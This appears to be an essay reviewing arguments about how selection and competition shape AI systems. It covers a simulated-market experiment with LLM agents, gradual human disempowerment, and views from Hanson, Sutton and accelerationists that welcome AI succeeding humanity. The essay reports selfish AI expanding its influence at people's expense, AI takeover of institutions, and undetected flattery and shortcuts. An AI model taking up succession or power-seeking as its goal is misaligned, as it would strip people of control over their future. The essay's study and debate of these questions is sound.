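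Whether AI systems count as descendants changes Hanson's own verdict on low fertility. Suppose each generation of the society whose 1,000 people have about 360 successors after three generations also builds 1,000 lasting AI systems that hold the society's values. After three generations, 3,360 people and AI systems would hold those values, more than three times as many as at the start. If the AI systems count as descendants, the society is growing, and its low birth rate is no longer good evidence that its culture is maladaptive, but if they don't count, they can't make up for the low fertility that Hanson considers the clearest symptom of drift.

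Hanson's cure also needs variety, which AI systems may not supply. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) cites a companion study in which three leading language models from different companies made forecasts on 568 questions. Their errors were strongly correlated (0.77). This doesn't prove that the models share values, but if a few similar models ran most of the economy, a mistake in their culture could spread as widely as the mistakes he sees in the culture of human elites.

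### What selection does to AI systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) was an early and influential argument that competition would shape AI systems for the worse. Species that behave selfishly towards other species usually have an advantage over those that don't, so Hendrycks expected the most successful AI agents to pursue their own interests with little regard for people.

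*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's paper, uses "selfish" for traits that expand AIs' influence at people's expense, whatever the AIs' motives. By this definition, an AI that helps engineers build cleverer but less understandable successors is selfish, even if it is only doing what they asked.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in 2025 that people mostly breed AI systems rather than release them into the wild. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with the selection that turned wild animals and plants into dogs, cattle and wheat. Under domestication, a docile animal leaves more offspring than a fierce one because the breeder prefers it. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) says that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. This seems right, and it shows that evolution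 doesn't automatically produce selfish AI, though breeders may still not get what they want.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested this with small populations of AI agents. Each population had 20 agents that used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. The experiment went like this:

1. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same sum, which involved multiplying pairs of five-digit numbers.
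2. Each agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer.
3. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. Another ignored mistakes but charged 1 unit for each token, a short piece of text, that an agent wrote.
4. Agents whose balance fell below zero left the population. The program replaced each one with an agent that had a rewritten version of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors.
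5. In a comparison group without money, the program removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with altered copies of other random agents.

The researchers ran each version ten times. They never told any agent about the payments or how well it had done, so none could plan to exploit the rules.

| Version | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
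|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, even though the market did not charge for accuracy itself, because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. In eight of its ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. The rise in accuracy without selection could have been due to chance, but it may mean that rewriting tends to make instructions more elaborate. If so, the charge for tokens was strong enough to reverse that tendency.

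In that market, an agent that got nine sums out of ten wrong was fitter than one that got most of them right, though nobody who wanted correct sums would call it better. The experiment also complicates the comparison with breeding, because Pilgrim and colleagues controlled the rules completely and one market still produced agents that were useless for their task. Similarly, chickens bred for fast growth often have weak legs. A real customer would notice wrong sums and stop paying, but flattery and hidden shortcuts are much harder to detect.

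Developers also select AI systems in less formal ways. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats scores on standard tests as a selection pressure, because models that score well attract funding and users, and developers build more new models from them. The study of AI architectures also counts researchers' intuitions, choice of tests and peer review as selection pressures. It warns of a loop in which researchers rely on AI tools and gradually favour designs that those tools can easily assess. AI systems would then influence which designs are selected, although people would still make the choices.

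### A culture that no longer needs people

A breeder can also lose the power to choose. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed people to take part. A government that depends on workers and taxpayers has a strong reason to keep them fairly healthy and content. If machines do the work more cheaply, that reason weakens, even if no AI system ever seeks power. According to the paper, the loss of human influence would probably be global and permanent, and people could eventually die out.

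Until now, every culture has depended on human beings to learn it. A custom that killed everyone who adopted it would soon have disappeared, and even celibate monks have to recruit other people's children. If AI systems can write, read and pass on ideas among themselves, a culture could flourish while its human members die out. Its cultural fitness would then be no evidence of how well people were doing. Hanson's argument that a value declines when its holders stop reproducing would also fail, unless machines counted as holders.

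*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. People who saw their pensions or votes becoming worthless might well interrupt that progress. But they would need to act while institutions still depended on them, and the paper on disempowerment warns that states could by then be using AI to shape what their citizens believe.

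*Gradual Disempowerment* warns that human flourishing could end, and it uses fitness only to explain how. Its warning would be the same even if the new institutions were the fittest that had ever existed.

### Whether competition would produce good values again

Beren is more hopeful about a world of many competing AIs. Fierce competition throughout evolutionary history still produced creatures that love their friends, play and punish cheats. Many kinds of plankton have long competed for the same sunlight without one replacing all the others. When one species becomes common, others evolve to exploit its weaknesses, which helps to preserve variety. Groups that cooperate also often defeat individuals who don't. A society of AIs might develop something like friendship or fairness for the same reasons people did.

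According to Beren, this depends on the agents having roughly equal power, something to gain from trade, ways to deal with cheats, memories of how others have behaved, good communication and limited ability to calculate. AIs might not meet these conditions. One system could become more powerful than all the rest together, or two could merge instead of trading. If AIs could read one another's minds, they might cooperate perfectly without needing anything like honour or trust.

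A reader in the LessWrong discussion of the talk *When does competition lead to recognisable values* objected that a capable AI could also work out when cooperation benefits it and cooperate only then. Real friendship means caring about a friend for their own sake, so a business partner who would betray you as soon as it became profitable isn't a friend, even if that moment never comes.

The objection is strong against anyone who expects competition to preserve friendship in very capable minds. It is weaker as a claim about all minds, since humans also evolved under competition and some of them care about friends for their own sake. Equal power may matter more than either side's psychology. Kindness evolved among people who needed one another, which gives little reason to expect that powerful AIs will be kind to people they no longer need.

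Carlsmith separates this problem from the question of who does the work. A parent who hires a guard to protect a child still supplies the values, though the guard does the work. Similarly, people could stop being competitive workers while AI systems worked for human purposes. But those purposes might themselves put people at a disadvantage. Someone who refuses to lie, however good their AI systems are, may lose to a rival who is willing to lie.

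The worst rivals he considers are a version of Shulman's "locusts" that want not only to spread but also to burn resources for its own sake. Ordinary rivals in an arms race can agree to build fewer weapons because both would rather spend the money on something else. No such bargain is possible with these locusts because they value the waste itself.

Even a locust world might contain more good than it first appears to. Carlsmith thinks any intelligent mind that can reflect on itself may turn out to be conscious, and locusts would need great intelligence to build spaceships and solve new problems. He still thinks it quite possible that unlimited competition would destroy most of what is good, and that the best futures require some restraint on it. He judges such a world by whether it would contain goods such as consciousness, joy, beauty and concern for the weak.

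### Whether AI successors would be worthy heirs

Some writers would welcome AI systems that replaced humanity. Hanson comes close to this in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), where he argues that future AIs will literally be our descendants, not rival aliens. He uses "genes" for whatever shapes the behaviour of later generations, and he thinks most such genes in humans have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Developers are giving AIs human tendencies such as love, laughter and inquiry, which AIs will pass on. He concludes that people who fight their AI descendants are making an evolutionary mistake, because natural selection doesn't favour putting one's own generation ahead of later ones. He compares them to people who keep everyone on Earth for fear that settlers in space will one day outnumber those at home. Hanson was still warning against treating AIs as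 outsiders in September 2026, in *Don't Other AIs*.

Hanson relies directly on fitness when he appeals to what natural selection favors, but what selection favors can differ from what is good. People who resist AI may be making a mistake by the standard of fitness, but so is a couple who stop at one child because they are happy with one. The comparison with settlers in space also assumes that the descendants will carry on what matters. Human settlers would almost certainly be conscious and love their children. Whether AIs will be conscious or love their descendants is part of what people disagree about.

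Soares thinks machines could inherit human values in a badly distorted form. People with contraception can satisfy desires that used to lead to children. Similarly, an AI trained on human values might learn to care about things that usually, but not always, go with goodness. With enough power, it could pursue those things without the goodness. For example, a system that praised friendship throughout its training might fill the world with an imitation of friendship that involves no actual friends.

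Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning, considers succession from humans to AI inevitable. He argues that no single authority speaks for humanity and that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and go beyond the human level. He also forecasts that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton adds that people can choose to see AIs as offspring and be proud of them, but pride in offspring usually depends on what they are like.

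Effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022, comes closest to using fitness as the standard. Its founders wanted technology to grow as fast as possible and appealed to a natural tendency for systems to get better at capturing energy. They said they had no special loyalty to biological life. Like Spencer, they treated the direction of a natural process as a guide to what people should do. But Bostrom's plague would also capture a great deal of energy as it turned the world's mammals into germs. Many accelerationists also hope for abundance and new kinds of conscious mind, which are better reasons for their view than the physics.

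Daniel Faggella, who writes about AI, proposes a higher standard, which he calls a "worthy successor". This is an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. He requires it to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers. That ability is related to fitness, but an unconscious swarm would not qualify even if it outgrew every rival.

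If the value of an outcome depends on consciousness, it matters whether competition would preserve consciousness. Lantz paraphrases Grace as saying that a process with no experience that only made a number go up would be worthless to her. Hanson suggested that makers could cheaply add experience to their AIs, and that customers who cared about it would pay for it. Grace thought some customers might prefer servants who felt nothing.

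Customers can see only how an AI behaves, so they would be paying for signs of experience rather than experience itself. The market that charged for tokens shows what can happen to a trait that buyers don't pay for. If consciousness takes extra computing, cheaper minds without it could outcompete conscious ones, as in Bostrom's story of the outsourcers. But if every sufficiently capable mind is conscious, competition won't remove consciousness. Nobody knows which is true, and an AI system's success in spreading isn't evidence for either.

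Even if our successors were conscious and admirable, that wouldn't justify every way of replacing us, just as parents can reasonably hope that their children will outdo them and still object to being killed by them. In *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, Hanson described the fear of AI as a form of the old conflict between generations, since parents have always worried that powerful children might not share their values. A reader replied in the same discussion that human children have seldom had both the power and the wish to exterminate their parents.
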